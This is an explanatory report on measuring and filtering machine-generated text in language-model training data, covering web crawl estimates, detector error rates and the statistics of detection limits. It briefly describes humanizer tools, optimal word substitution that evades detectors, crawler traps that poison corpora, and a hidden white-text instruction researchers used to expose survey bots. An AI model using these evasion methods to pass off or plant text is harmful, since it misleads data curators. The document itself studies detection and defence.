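# Detecting machine-generated text in AI training data, and what online survey fraud teaches about it

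## How machine-generated text enters training data and what can give it away

A language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from examples. Its developers first train it on trillions of words of existing text, mostly from the web, and then refine it with judgements and sample answers from paid workers. For a long time developers could assume that people had written almost all of this material, at least in English. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, chatbots have become everyday writing tools, and some of their output now ends up in later models' training data. Researchers worry about this mainly because models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output can lose quality and variety, an effect known as model collapse.

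Machine-generated text is text whose wording a language model produced, such as a product description that a chatbot composed from a one-line request. Machine-edited text is text that a person wrote and a model then revised, lightly or heavily, such as an essay whose grammar a chatbot corrected. Many texts fall somewhere between the two. A detector is any method that scores how likely a text is to be machine-generated.

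### The pretraining corpus and feedback data

The pretraining corpus is the large body of text on which developers first train a model. They measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Much of the text comes from the archive of Common Crawl, a nonprofit founded in 2007. Its crawler, a program that follows links across the web, saves the pages it reaches. The organisation publishes a new snapshot about once a month, and the one for October 2026 holds 2.16 billion pages. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, filtered Common Crawl data supplied more than 80% of the tokens. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out that the archive leaves out pages that require a login, and therefore much of social media. Pew Research Center, in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026), adds that the archive probably underrepresents sites with paywalls.

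Developers filter a snapshot heavily before they train on it. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model of that name, describes this process in unusual detail. The developers started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots, the last from December 2024. They dropped spam and adult sites, pages of extreme length, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages in languages other than English, which left about 39 billion. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates cut that to 9.7 billion. They then sorted the pages by topic, scored them for quality and drew the final mix of 5.93 trillion tokens, which is 76% web pages, with the rest mostly academic papers and code.

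None of these steps tests for machine authorship. The quality score may even favor pages that read like a chatbot's answers, because the developers trained it on examples of good writing that included UltraChat and WildChat, two collections of chatbot conversations.

Commercial developers disclose less, but they do fill in a European Commission form, the *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which sets a minimum for what they should publish. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, including Common Crawl and pages that OpenAI's own crawler collected up to about May 2026. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also lists Common Crawl, along with Anthropic's own crawler, which ran until July 2026. The web text available to both models therefore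 includes more than three years of pages from after ChatGPT's release.

Feedback data comes later and in much smaller amounts. It consists of the labels, ratings, comparisons and sample answers that developers pay people to give. In a typical comparison, a worker reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one. Training then makes answers like the preferred one more likely. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it engages workers through data-work platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and probe the model for failures. OpenAI mentions vendors in its summary, as well as experienced professionals who create examples of real office work.

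### How model output gets in uninvited

The simplest way for machine-generated text to enter training data is through ordinary web pages. A shop owner asks a chatbot for a product description, or a site operator generates a thousand articles on popular search terms. The pages go online, and a crawler saves them. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025) looks at sites whose text comes mostly from models and suggests that some of them exist to earn advertising revenue.

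Comments, reviews and forum posts can enter training data in the same way when users have a chatbot write them. Login walls keep crawlers out of much of the sites where people post most, but crawlers still reach other sites where users write the pages. Some of these, such as blogspot.com and fandom.com, are among the most frequent domains in Common Crawl, and OpenAI's summary lists "community" sites among the sources of its own crawl.

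Machine translation is much older than chatbots, and free services have existed online since late 1997. A publisher writes or buys an article in English, runs it through a translation program into dozens of languages and posts all the versions. A crawler treats each one as an ordinary page in Swahili or Estonian. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, studied this in snapshots from December 2017 to February 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and they also suspect that the motive is advertising money. Translation fits the definition of machine-generated text a little awkwardly, because the content may come from a person and the older programs were not chatbots. The distinction hardly matters to someone training a model on Estonian, since a machine chose the Estonian words. Small languages have the least other text to dilute such pages,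 and Global Voices' *Lost in translation* (2026) describes poor machine translations in these languages, which developers then scrape for training.

Machine-generated text can enter feedback data through people whom developers pay to write answers, since they can paste the question into a chatbot and submit its output. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) describe a continuum of AI use in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*. It ranges from a study participant asking a model to translate the instructions or polish a sentence to an AI system operating the browser and completing the whole task with hardly any human involvement. Most of this range counts as AI assistance, meaning that a human respondent or annotator uses a model for some or all answers.

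Workers often submit a label or a choice instead of prose. A model can still influence these answers, but there is no wording to inspect. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which annotators saw a model's suggested labels and tended to adopt them. The researchers knew a model was involved because they supplied the suggestions. When a worker consults a chatbot in another window, the label looks the same, and the people collecting it don't know a model was involved.

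### Synthetic data that developers add on purpose

Developers also deliberately generate very large amounts of training text, usually called synthetic data. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) had a small model rewrite web pages as tables, tutorials, lists of questions and answers, and math word problems, and released 486 billion tokens of the result. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, of which about 6.5 trillion are rephrased web text. According to OpenAI's summary, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 generated some of the training data for GPT-6 Astra.

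So machine-generated text in a training set is not, by itself, a sign that something went wrong. Synthetic data differs from machine-generated pages picked up in a web crawl because the developer knows which model wrote each passage, from what source and on what instructions, and can decide how much to include. Users' conversations with a chatbot, which Anthropic's summary also lists where users permit it, are partly machine-generated, but the developer knows which parts. The developer has none of this information about a machine-generated page from the crawl, which may be well written and accurate or may be one of many variations on an article that was wrong to begin with. The European form likewise has a section for synthetic data that the provider created or commissioned, but no line for model output collected in the crawl.

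### Counting a detector's mistakes

A detector makes two kinds of mistake, each with its own rate. In an invented example, a developer runs a detector on 1,000 web pages, 350 of which are machine-generated.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-generated pages | 315 | 35 | 350 |
| Human-written pages | 13 | 637 | 650 |
| All pages | 328 | 672 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of machine-generated pages that the detector flags, here 315 of 350, or 90%. The miss rate is the remaining 10%. The false positive rate is the share of human pages that the detector wrongly flags, here 13 of 650, or 2%. It differs from the share of flagged pages that are human, which is 13 of 328, or about 4%, and which changes with the mix of pages even if the detector stays the same. If the developer deletes everything flagged, 672 pages remain, and 35 of them (about 5%) are still machine-generated.

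Most detectors return a score, and someone has to choose the threshold for flagging a page. Pew Research Center used a detector that scores pages from 0 to 1 and flagged every page that scored 0.2 or higher. Lowering the threshold raises both sensitivity and the false positive rate, so judging a detector requires both numbers.

The table also assumes that every page belongs in one row or the other, which is not true of machine-edited text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) puts pages that a model wrote and pages that a model revised in a single category, so by its definition a flag on a lightly corrected essay is correct. A developer who is willing to train on that essay should count the same flag as a false positive.

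A detector's error rates are hard to estimate because nobody knows the true origin of most web pages. Visokay and colleagues estimate the false positive rate largely from pages that Common Crawl saved before 2022, when machine-generated text was rare, and sensitivity from test collections of known origin. They also let the error rates vary with factors such as language and type of site, because a rate measured on one sort of text may not hold for another.

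### Five kinds of signal

The wording of a text is the most obvious evidence. Models favour certain words, phrases and punctuation, and one family of detectors measures how predictable the text is to another language model. Cruder clues include the asterisks and hash signs that a chatbot uses for formatting and that a hasty worker forgets to delete. Visokay and colleagues note that the same patterns occur in human writing. Rilla and colleagues add that people who read a lot of chatbot prose may begin to write like it.

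How a respondent behaves while answering is evidence of how they produced the text. Pasting in 200 words at once, or finishing a twenty-minute task in three minutes, suggests machine-generated text however natural the answer sounds. Typing speed and mouse movements can also be evidence. These signals are available only if someone recorded them during the task.

A third source of evidence is provenance, which means where a text came from, including the identity and history of whoever supplied it. A survey company can check identity documents or exclude an account with a bad record. It can also use response fingerprinting to recognise the same respondent behind several accounts by device, network, timing or pattern of answers. For a web page, the equivalent evidence is the site, its owner, what it has published before and the date. A page that a crawler saved in 2019 cannot contain ChatGPT's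 output, however it reads.

A model's operator can also make its output traceable. One way is to add a watermark, a statistical pattern put into the text during generation that a matching test can later detect. Another is to keep a record of everything the model produces, so that others could check a suspect passage against it. Both methods need the operator's cooperation, which is hard to get when anyone can download a capable model and run it privately.

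Finally, some evidence appears only in statistics over many texts. Pew Research Center observes that detectors misjudge individual documents, but that certain words and punctuation marks are clearly more frequent in machine-generated text across very large collections. Those differences can be enough to estimate what share of a collection is machine-generated without classifying any single page. Other statistics can flag particular items. Thompson and colleagues count the languages in which the same sentence appears on the web. They treat a high count as a sign of machine translation, because the measured quality of the translations falls as the number of languages rises. Near-identical answers from several workers are also suspicious, even if each answer would pass on its own.

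### Why survey research is a useful comparison

People who run online surveys have fought fake respondents for longer than developers have worried about their training data. Many recruit from a survey panel, a pool of registered people whom a company pays to answer questions. Because the company pays per completed questionnaire, people can make money by automating the answers, which was cheap to do even before chatbots. Survey researchers added attention checks (items with a known right answer), CAPTCHAs, fingerprinting and many other defenses, and the people they were trying to catch adapted. The latest step is the survey agent, an AI system that completes a survey in a browser without a person answering. Rilla and colleagues describe this process as an arms race.

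Online surveys are a very close comparison for feedback data because the workforces overlap. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had paid online workers for free-text answers. Of those 100, 38 had done so to train models and 33 to run opinion surveys, and the platforms they used most were Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk. Large laboratories may well supervise their vendors more strictly than a doctoral student supervises a Prolific task, so fraud may be less common in their data than in surveys, but the workers have the same incentive to finish quickly.

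The comparison with surveys is looser for web pages. A survey researcher can question respondents and observe them as they answer. Rilla and colleagues list blocking copy and paste, asking for spoken answers, and holding a live video session as ways to do this. In one study, they hid an instruction in white text that people could not see but a program reading the page could, so an answer containing the word "hazelnut" revealed that a program had responded. A web page is already written when a crawler collects it, so the developer can investigate the site but cannot time the author or ask a follow-up question. There are also billions of pages, so even the computing expense of scoring them matters. Visokay and colleagues ran one of their two detectors only on English pages because it performed too poorly in other languages to justify that expense.

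Mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. A developer who wrongly discards one page loses very little, but a worker whom a researcher wrongly accuses may lose the payment and access to the platform.

The biggest difference between survey fraud and machine-generated web text is motive. Dishonest respondents get paid only if they pass the checks, whereas most web publishers write for readers, search engines and advertisers, and have no reason to care whether a developer's filter catches their pages. That should make machine-generated text easier to detect on the web, but some site owners deliberately feed junk to AI crawlers. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) follows one tool for doing this, Nepenthes, which traps crawlers in a maze of generated pages. Common Crawl saved 53 pages of one maze in 2025, and a search of part of FineWeb, a public training corpus built from Common Crawl, found one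 of them.

Adaptation covers any change in the screened text or respondents that weakens a detector, whether or not anyone meant to weaken it. A publisher might want only to satisfy a client or rank well in search results when it runs articles through a humanizer, a tool that rewrites machine-generated text so that detectors classify it as human-written. A detector can also weaken when the publisher changes nothing, because the chatbot company releases a new model that writes differently from the one the detector was trained on.

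## How much of the crawled web is machine-generated

Several research groups have run detectors over large samples of web pages to estimate how much machine-generated text a crawler now collects. Their figures for 2025 and 2026 range from 10% to about 50%. Much of that spread arises because the groups counted different things, so the figures conflict less than they seem to.

### Five measurements

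Pew Research Center drew 10,000 English-language pages at random from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots, covering January 2021 to July 2026. It scored them with Open Pangram, a free detector that the company Pangram trained on labelled examples of human and machine writing. In 10% of the pages from July 2026, Pew found signs that a model had written or substantially edited the text.

Between 10% and 15% of the pages carry a publication date in their code, so Pew Research Center could tell which of those were published after ChatGPT's release. In the July 2026 sample, the detector flagged 35% of these newer pages. Pages with a date are not a random subset, because news articles and blog posts probably carry one more often than product listings do. The flagged share among other new pages could be quite different.

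Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled new pages from the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that keeps historical copies of web pages. They counted a page as new in the month the Archive first saved it. Their 33 monthly samples run from August 2022 to May 2025, with a target of 10,000 addresses a month and no more than one per site. They took the longest paragraph from each English page and, if it had at least 100 words, ran it through Pangram's commercial detector. By mid-2025 the detector classified about 35% of new pages as machine-generated or machine-edited, up from roughly zero before ChatGPT.

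Visokay and colleagues analyzed the largest sample, 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. They kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text and corrected the results for detector errors. They estimate that 24% of such pages contained machine-generated or machine-edited text in August 2026. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

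They also ranked sites by PageRank, which scores a site higher when many well-linked sites link to it. The share was 11.6% in the top group, about 900 sites such as WordPress.org and the European Union's. It was 27.5% in the bottom group, which is mostly small businesses, local organizations and personal sites. The share also varied by language, from 33% for pages only in English to 17% for pages with no English. By domain, it was 29.5% on .com sites and about 6% on .edu and .gov sites.

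Graphite, a marketing firm, counts only articles. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports that in Graphite's 2025 study of 65,000 web addresses, machine-generated articles briefly outnumbered human ones in November 2024 and then stayed about level with them. Graphite's newer study, *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (May 2026), averaged the results of three commercial detectors on 55,400 English articles. Mostly machine-generated articles made up 36% of new articles within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two years, and their share has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Graphite suspects the share levelled off because publishers found that such articles do badly in search results.

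*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) classifies whole English-language sites by whether their prose is mostly machine-generated. It bases this on the scores of 15 pages per site from Binoculars, a detector that measures how predictable a text is to language models. By this test, the share of mostly machine-generated sites in Common Crawl grew from 2.0% in late 2022 to 20.9% in the first seven months of 2026. He and Govindan consider this a lower bound because cheap open detectors like Binoculars miss text from the newest models.

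All of these figures are far below the 90% that a 2022 Europol report expected by 2026, according to Axios. But the five estimates are not all independent, because every group except He and Govindan used a Pangram detector, alone or alongside other detectors, and would share its mistakes.

### Why the figures differ

The machine-generated share depends heavily on the age of the pages. A crawler saves old pages along with new ones, so an article from 2015 can appear in a 2026 snapshot. This is how Pew Research Center could get 10% for all pages and 35% for recent dated pages using the same snapshot and detector. For someone training on a full snapshot, the share among all pages is the relevant figure. The share among new pages gives some idea of how that figure will change.

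The estimate also depends on the minimum page length. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with less than about 80 English words because detectors are unreliable on short passages. This removed 42% of what Common Crawl had captured and raised their estimate of the machine-generated share. They put that share at 30% for pages of 300 words or more and 15% for pages under 150 words, although part of the difference may come from detectors missing more in short texts. They calculate that with no minimum length, and with menus and other boilerplate left in, the same detector would flag only 13% to 19% of English pages, which is much closer to Pew Research Center's 10%. Developers also drop very short pages before training, so the share in a filtered corpus could be higher than in the raw crawl.

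Some of the remaining gap probably comes from the threshold. Pew Research Center chose a cutoff that would bring Open Pangram's results close to those of Pangram's commercial detector, and it flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. Visokay and colleagues used a different setting, which flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022. They subtract such false positives statistically, as described below, whereas Pew reports the flagged share uncorrected.

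The groups also differ on whether to count machine-edited text. Graphite tries to count only articles that are mostly machine-generated, and He and Govindan exclude sites where a model polished human writing. The other three groups count edited pages. Even groups with the same definition can count different things if they use different detectors. Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram flagged 94% of a set of essays that people had written together with a model, while Binoculars flagged 34%.

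How sites are sampled also affects the estimate. Dolezal and colleagues took one page per site, which gives a local plumber's website the same weight as a large newspaper's. This probably raised their figure, since machine-generated text is most common on sites that few others link to.

| Source | What it counted | Minimum text | Edited text included? | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | English pages of any age, July 2026 | None reported | Yes, if substantial | 10% |
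| Pew Research Center | Dated English pages from after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 snapshot | None reported | Yes, if substantial | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, one per site, mid-2025 | A paragraph of 100 words | Yes | About 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age and language, August 2026 | 500 characters | Yes | 24%, corrected for errors |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 100 words | Only if most of the text | 50% |
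| He and Govindan | English sites, January to July 2026 | 15 pages of about 150 words | No | 20.9% |

The two 35% figures in the table match partly by coincidence. One covers everything dated since November 2022, including the early months when few people used chatbots for writing, and the other covers new pages in mid-2025.

Graphite and Visokay and colleagues also appear to disagree about the trend, since Graphite finds a plateau and Visokay and colleagues find an acceleration. A level share among new articles is compatible with a rising share in the whole crawl, because new pages are added and old ones disappear. It is harder to reconcile with a faster rise. If pages turn over at a steady rate, growth should slow as the share in the crawl approaches the share among new articles. But Visokay and colleagues estimate that growth among English-only pages increased from 6.7 to 10.8 percentage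 points a year. Other kinds of pages, such as descriptions of products and services, may now be changing faster than articles, or the detector may have started to make more mistakes.

### Correcting for detector errors

The share of pages that a detector flags is the sum of the correct flags and the false ones:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share)

Solving this for the true share gives a formula known as the Rogan–Gladen correction:

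true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Suppose a detector flags 10% of pages and has a false positive rate of 1%. If its sensitivity is 90%, the true share of machine-generated pages is (0.10 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or about 10%, because the two kinds of error almost cancel out. If its sensitivity is 60%, the true share is about 15%, and at 40% it is about 23%.

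These numbers are only an illustration. The choice of pages seems to matter much more than low sensitivity in explaining why Pew Research Center reports 10% and Visokay and colleagues report 24%. The comparable estimate for English pages is 33%. On English test collections, Open Pangram caught between 66% and 100% of the texts that a model had written or revised. If those rates held for Pew Research Center's sample, the corrected figure would be between 9% and 14%, still well below 33%.

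To use the formula, researchers need both error rates. They can estimate the false positive rate from pages from before 2022, since nearly every flag on those pages is a mistake.

Visokay and colleagues did this with 30 snapshots from 2019 to 2021, and their results show why a control from the web itself is useful. They had set Open Pangram's threshold to flag 1% of the human texts in standard test collections, but it flagged 4.5% of the old web pages that were only in English and 28.5% of those in English and another language. The false flags clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates set off the detector. They also ran 20,100 of the old pages through Pangram's newer commercial detector. It flagged only two, neither of which was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged, so those 1,593 flags were almost certainly mistakes.

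Visokay and colleagues had to estimate sensitivity from test collections, which may not resemble the web. The problem is worse for languages other than English. In a collection covering eight of them, Open Pangram caught only 36% of the machine-generated texts, which came from 2023 models. Depending on the assumptions, the researchers' estimate of the machine-generated share ranges from 13% to 18% for pages without English, compared with 32% to 34% for English-only pages.

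The control also assumes that a detector is as likely to flag human writing today as it was in 2020. That may be wrong if templates have changed or people have picked up habits from chatbots. Visokay and colleagues therefore let both error rates shift once, after 2021. Under reasonable variations of this model, the estimated machine-generated share for August 2026 is between 22.3% and 24.2%. Without the shift, the estimate is 27.7%, and the model fits the data much worse.

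In a small pilot, they instead let the false positive rate drift gradually from one snapshot to the next. The estimate for the end of the period then ranged from 9% to 22%, and the share declined in the last part of the series. This happened because an increase in flagged pages can come from either more machine-generated pages or more false positives, and the data alone can't distinguish the two. Their second detector, Binoculars, didn't help much, since it flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged in recent snapshots. The uncertainty about the 24% is therefore much wider than their reported interval of 22.9% to 24.4%, and the acceleration is less certain than the long-term rise. The long-term rise also appears in He and Govindan's count, which used Binoculars alone.

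### Why a good estimate does not give a verdict on one page

Pages with English and another language illustrate the difference. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 20% of them contained machine-generated or machine-edited text in August 2026. Out of 1,000 such pages, about 200 would contain such text and 800 would be human-written. If Open Pangram still wrongly flagged 28.5% of the human-written pages, it would make 228 false flags and at most 200 correct ones, so more than half of its flags would be wrong.

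The estimate for the group can still be reasonable, because researchers know roughly how many false flags to expect and can subtract that number from the total. But they do not know which pages were falsely flagged, and someone judging a single page needs to know that.

Even with a much lower false positive rate, many of a detector's flags can be wrong when machine-generated text is rare. He and Govindan give the example of a web where 5% of sites are mostly machine-generated. If a detector caught all of these sites and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others, about one in six of its flags would be wrong.

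Two detectors can also find similar shares of machine-generated pages while flagging different pages. Pew Research Center ran 62,370 pages through both Open Pangram and Pangram's commercial detector, and the overall shares were reasonably close. The two gave the same answer for 96% of pages, but they would have agreed on about 90% by chance because both classify most pages as human. That estimate is based on the Cohen's kappa of 0.61 that Pew reports, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

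People sometimes treat a detector's flag on a single text as proof that a machine wrote it. Visokay and colleagues describe how the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review in October 2026, after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The story's author denies using AI, and the review had not concluded when Visokay and colleagues wrote. The detector's false positive rate across thousands of stories would not show whether it was wrong about this one.

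He and Govindan found that judging a site from several pages was more accurate than judging it from one. With one page per site, they wrongly flagged 0.70% of human sites and missed 15.2% of machine-generated ones. With 15 pages, the rates fell to 0.12% and 1.5%. They tested sites from 2014 and copies of such sites in which models had rewritten the main text from a short description, so the miss rate may be higher for real machine-generated sites and newer models.

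Combining scores from many pages of a site helps when errors vary from page to page, because the correct scores then outnumber the wrong ones. Errors that affect every page of a site do not average out. For instance, Binoculars flagged a site that hosts the Bible, because that text appears so often in training data that it is very predictable to language models. The approach also requires enough text from each site. Of the roughly 1.3 million sites that He and Govindan drew from Common Crawl, only about 117,000 had 15 English pages that passed their filters.

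### Diversity, sentiment and accuracy

Averages over many pages can also show how writing on the web is changing. Pew Research Center found that em dashes rose from 5.8 to 11.2 per 10,000 words between January 2023 and January 2026. A group of words that chatbots favor, such as "delve" and "testament", rose from 11.9 to 26.0.

Dolezal and colleagues tested whether the web has become more uniform, more cheerful or less accurate as machine-generated text has spread. For each monthly sample, they calculated how much of the text was machine-generated or machine-edited and an average for each property. They then checked whether that amount correlated with each average across the months.

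The researchers found that pages were more similar in meaning in months with more machine-generated text (a correlation of 0.47). To measure similarity, they used a language model to turn each page into a list of numbers that represents its content, then compared pairs of pages. The machine-generated and machine-edited pages were 33% more similar to each other than the remaining pages were, although both groups were very diverse, with average similarities of 0.070 and 0.053 on a scale where 1 means the same content. This finding is relevant to training because model collapse involves a loss of variety, but it does not show how much these pages would harm a model.

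Positive sentiment also rose with machine-generated text (a correlation of 0.56). Machine-generated and machine-edited pages had an average positivity score of 0.70, compared with 0.34 for the others.

They did not find a significant link with factual errors, uniform writing style, the number of outbound links or wordiness. In their survey of American adults, however, 75% leaned towards agreeing that they encounter more false information as AI content spreads, and 83% that individual writing styles are disappearing.

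Both the positive and the negative results need some caution. A correlation over 33 months cannot separate the effect of machine-generated text from the effects of anything else that changed in that period. Comparing machine-generated pages with other pages avoids that problem, but the two groups may differ in purpose. He and Govindan found that mostly machine-generated sites sell goods and services more often than other sites do, and sales copy tends to be cheerful whether a person or a machine writes it.

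The accuracy result is especially weak evidence that nothing has changed. Dolezal and colleagues had a model extract up to five factual claims from each page and paid 50 people to check them. Each person received claims from five pages, so the test covered at most 250 pages, or fewer than eight a month. A moderate rise in errors could easily go unnoticed in a sample that small.

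## What probability theory says about detecting and filtering text

Estimates of how much of the web is machine-generated depend on detectors whose error rates researchers know only roughly. Probability theory sets a limit on how low those rates can be, though it cannot give the rates for a real detector. It also gives a simple formula for how much machine-generated text remains after a developer filters a corpus.

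### A limit on every detector

If people and models sometimes produce the same text, no detector can tell from that text alone which of them wrote it. How accurate a detector can be therefore depends on how much human and machine writing overlap, which statisticians measure with total variation distance (TV). TV is half the sum, over every possible text, of the absolute difference between the probability that a person would write it and the probability that a model would. TV is 0 if people and models write every text equally often, and 1 if they never write the same text.

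In an invented example, human and machine pages differ in only one respect: 40% of human pages end with a summary, compared with 60% of machine pages. The difference is 0.2 for pages with a summary and 0.2 for pages without one, so TV is (0.2 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.2. A detector that flags every page with a summary has a sensitivity of 60% and a false positive rate of 40%. The gap between those rates is also 0.2, and no other way of flagging pages produces a larger gap. The same rule holds for any detector and any two kinds of text:

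sensitivity ≤ false positive rate + TV

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used this rule to derive a limit on AUROC, a common measure of how well a detector performs across all thresholds. AUROC is the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. It equals the probability that a random machine-generated text scores higher than a random human one, with ties counting as half. A detector that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that ranks every machine-generated text above every human text has an AUROC of 1. The limit is:

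AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

It comes from the highest curve that the rule allows. This curve starts at a sensitivity of TV, rises by the same amount as the false positive rate, and stays flat once sensitivity reaches 1. The area above it is a right triangle with legs of length 1 − TV, so the area below is 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, which is the same expression.

With a TV of 0.2, the limit on AUROC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. Even the best possible detector may not reach this limit. In the example with summaries, it achieves an AUROC of only 0.60. An AUROC of 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55. A developer who wants to catch 90% of machine-generated pages while flagging only 1% of human ones needs a TV of at least 0.89.

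### Collecting more text from the same source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that this limit is too pessimistic for many practical cases, because it applies to one text at a time. Someone checking whether a program runs a Twitter account can combine evidence from hundreds of posts, even if each post is only weak evidence.

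Suppose a detector checks 100 pages from each site in the invented example and flags the site if more than 50 of them end with a summary. A human site has 40 such pages on average and a machine site has 60. The detector would wrongly flag about 2% of the human sites and miss about 3% of the machine ones. With one page per site, both error rates were 40%.

Chakraborty and colleagues calculate how many independent texts are enough to reach a given AUROC:

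number of texts = (1/TV²) × ln(2 / (1 − AUROC))

For a TV of 0.2 and an AUROC of 0.99, this gives 133 texts. The derivation assumes that the best detector always reaches the upper limit on AUROC, which is not always true. Without that assumption, the same argument requires 231 texts. Either way, the number grows with the square of 1/TV, so halving the difference between human and machine writing quadruples the number of texts needed.

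This is a good reason to judge whole websites or accounts where possible, as He and Govindan did with 15 pages per site. A company that buys feedback data could pool all of a worker's answers, including short ones that reveal little on their own. But the calculation depends on several conditions that real sites and workers may not meet.

The texts have to be independent. If a site's template adds a summary to every page, 100 pages are no more informative than one. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to texts that partly depend on each other and find that a detector then needs more texts.

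The texts also have to come from a single source. If a model writes one in ten of a site's pages and people write the rest, the TV between that site's pages and ordinary human pages falls from 0.2 to 0.02. The formula then requires about 13,000 pages instead of 133. Even with that many, the detector would show only that a model had written some of the pages, not which ones. The same problem arises when a worker uses a chatbot for a few answers.

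More text can even make a detector more likely to be wrong about an unusual writer. Suppose a human blogger ends 60% of her posts with a summary. A detector that sees one post has a 60% chance of flagging it, but a detector that sees 100 posts would flag her blog about 97% of the time. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, points out that both 2023 papers treat human writing as a single known distribution. But writers differ, and a detector usually has no record of how a particular person writes.

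Editing can also cancel the advantage of having more text. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (Li, Chakraborty and Tewari, 2026) studies a simplified model of writing in which each word depends on a fixed number of preceding words and an editor replaces some of the machine's words. If the editor replaces less than a certain share of the words, a suitable detector's errors shrink towards zero as the text gets longer. At or above that share, the worst-case false positive and miss rates add up to at least 100%, however long the text is.

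That boundary depends on how closely the model resembles the most similar human writer. If the model is at most 1.25 times as likely as that writer to choose any particular word in any context, replacing 20% of its words in the best possible way would make its text indistinguishable from the writer's. An ordinary editor would not know which replacements to make. The 20% figure therefore applies to a well-informed person trying to evade detection, and does not imply that correcting a fifth of a chatbot's words normally hides their origin.

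### What the theory leaves open about current models

The two 2023 results are compatible because Sadasivan and colleagues limit how well a detector can perform with one observation, while Chakraborty and colleagues show how quickly its performance can improve with more. Neither result gives the TV between human writing and a current chatbot's output, which researchers cannot calculate directly because there are far too many possible texts.

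Sadasivan and colleagues separately argue that TV falls as models improve, which would make detection harder. They tested this with small neural networks that learned artificial sequences of three tokens, and with four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019. For GPT-2, they sorted all tokens into five groups and compared only the sequences of groups. In both tests, larger models had a smaller TV.

This is weak evidence about today's chatbots. Sorting tokens into five groups can hide differences between human and machine writing, so the real total variation distance could be much larger than the estimates. GPT-2 also learned only to imitate web text, while chatbots are further trained on feedback data, which may move their writing away from what people usually write. A more capable model could therefore be easier to recognize.

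Tests of actual detectors are more informative, at least when the detectors succeed. Rearranging the rule above shows that TV is at least sensitivity minus the false positive rate. If a detector catches 90% of the machine-generated texts in some collection and flags 1% of the human ones, the TV for those two kinds of text is at least about 0.89, so the theory can't be used to argue that detecting them is impossible. A detector's failure is harder to interpret, because a better detector might have succeeded. Success with one model and one kind of writing also does not guarantee success with others.

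The limit also depends on what the detector can observe. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) explains that a watermark increases the difference between human and machine text, and that a signed record of how someone produced a text adds evidence that the words alone do not contain. An interviewer can also choose each question based on the previous answers, looking for questions that people and models answer differently.

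### How much machine-generated text a filter leaves behind

A developer who filters a corpus needs to know what the remaining text will be like. *From Collapse to Improvement* (Bakshi and Chakraborty, 2026), a study of repeated training, gives a formula for this. Let *a* be the human share of the corpus before filtering. Let *e1* be the false positive rate, which is the share of human text that the filter wrongly discards, and *e2* the miss rate, which is the share of machine-generated text that it fails to discard.

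The filter keeps a fraction 1 − e1 of the human text, so human text that survives makes up a(1 − e1) of the original corpus. Machine-generated text starts as 1 − a of the corpus, and the filter keeps a fraction e2 of it, which leaves (1 − a)e2. Dividing the surviving human text by everything that survives gives:

human share after filtering = a(1 − e1) / [a(1 − e1) + (1 − a)e2]

Suppose a developer collects 10,000 new pages, of which 65% are human-written, and uses a filter that discards only 1% of human pages. The developer starts with 6,500 human pages and keeps 6,435 of them. The number of machine-generated pages left among the original 3,500 depends on the miss rate:

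| Miss rate | Machine-generated pages kept | All pages kept | Machine-generated share after filtering | Smallest TV that allows these error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 105 | 6,540 | 1.6% | 0.96 |
| 50% | 1,750 | 8,185 | 21.4% | 0.49 |
| 96% | 3,360 | 9,795 | 34.3% | 0.03 |

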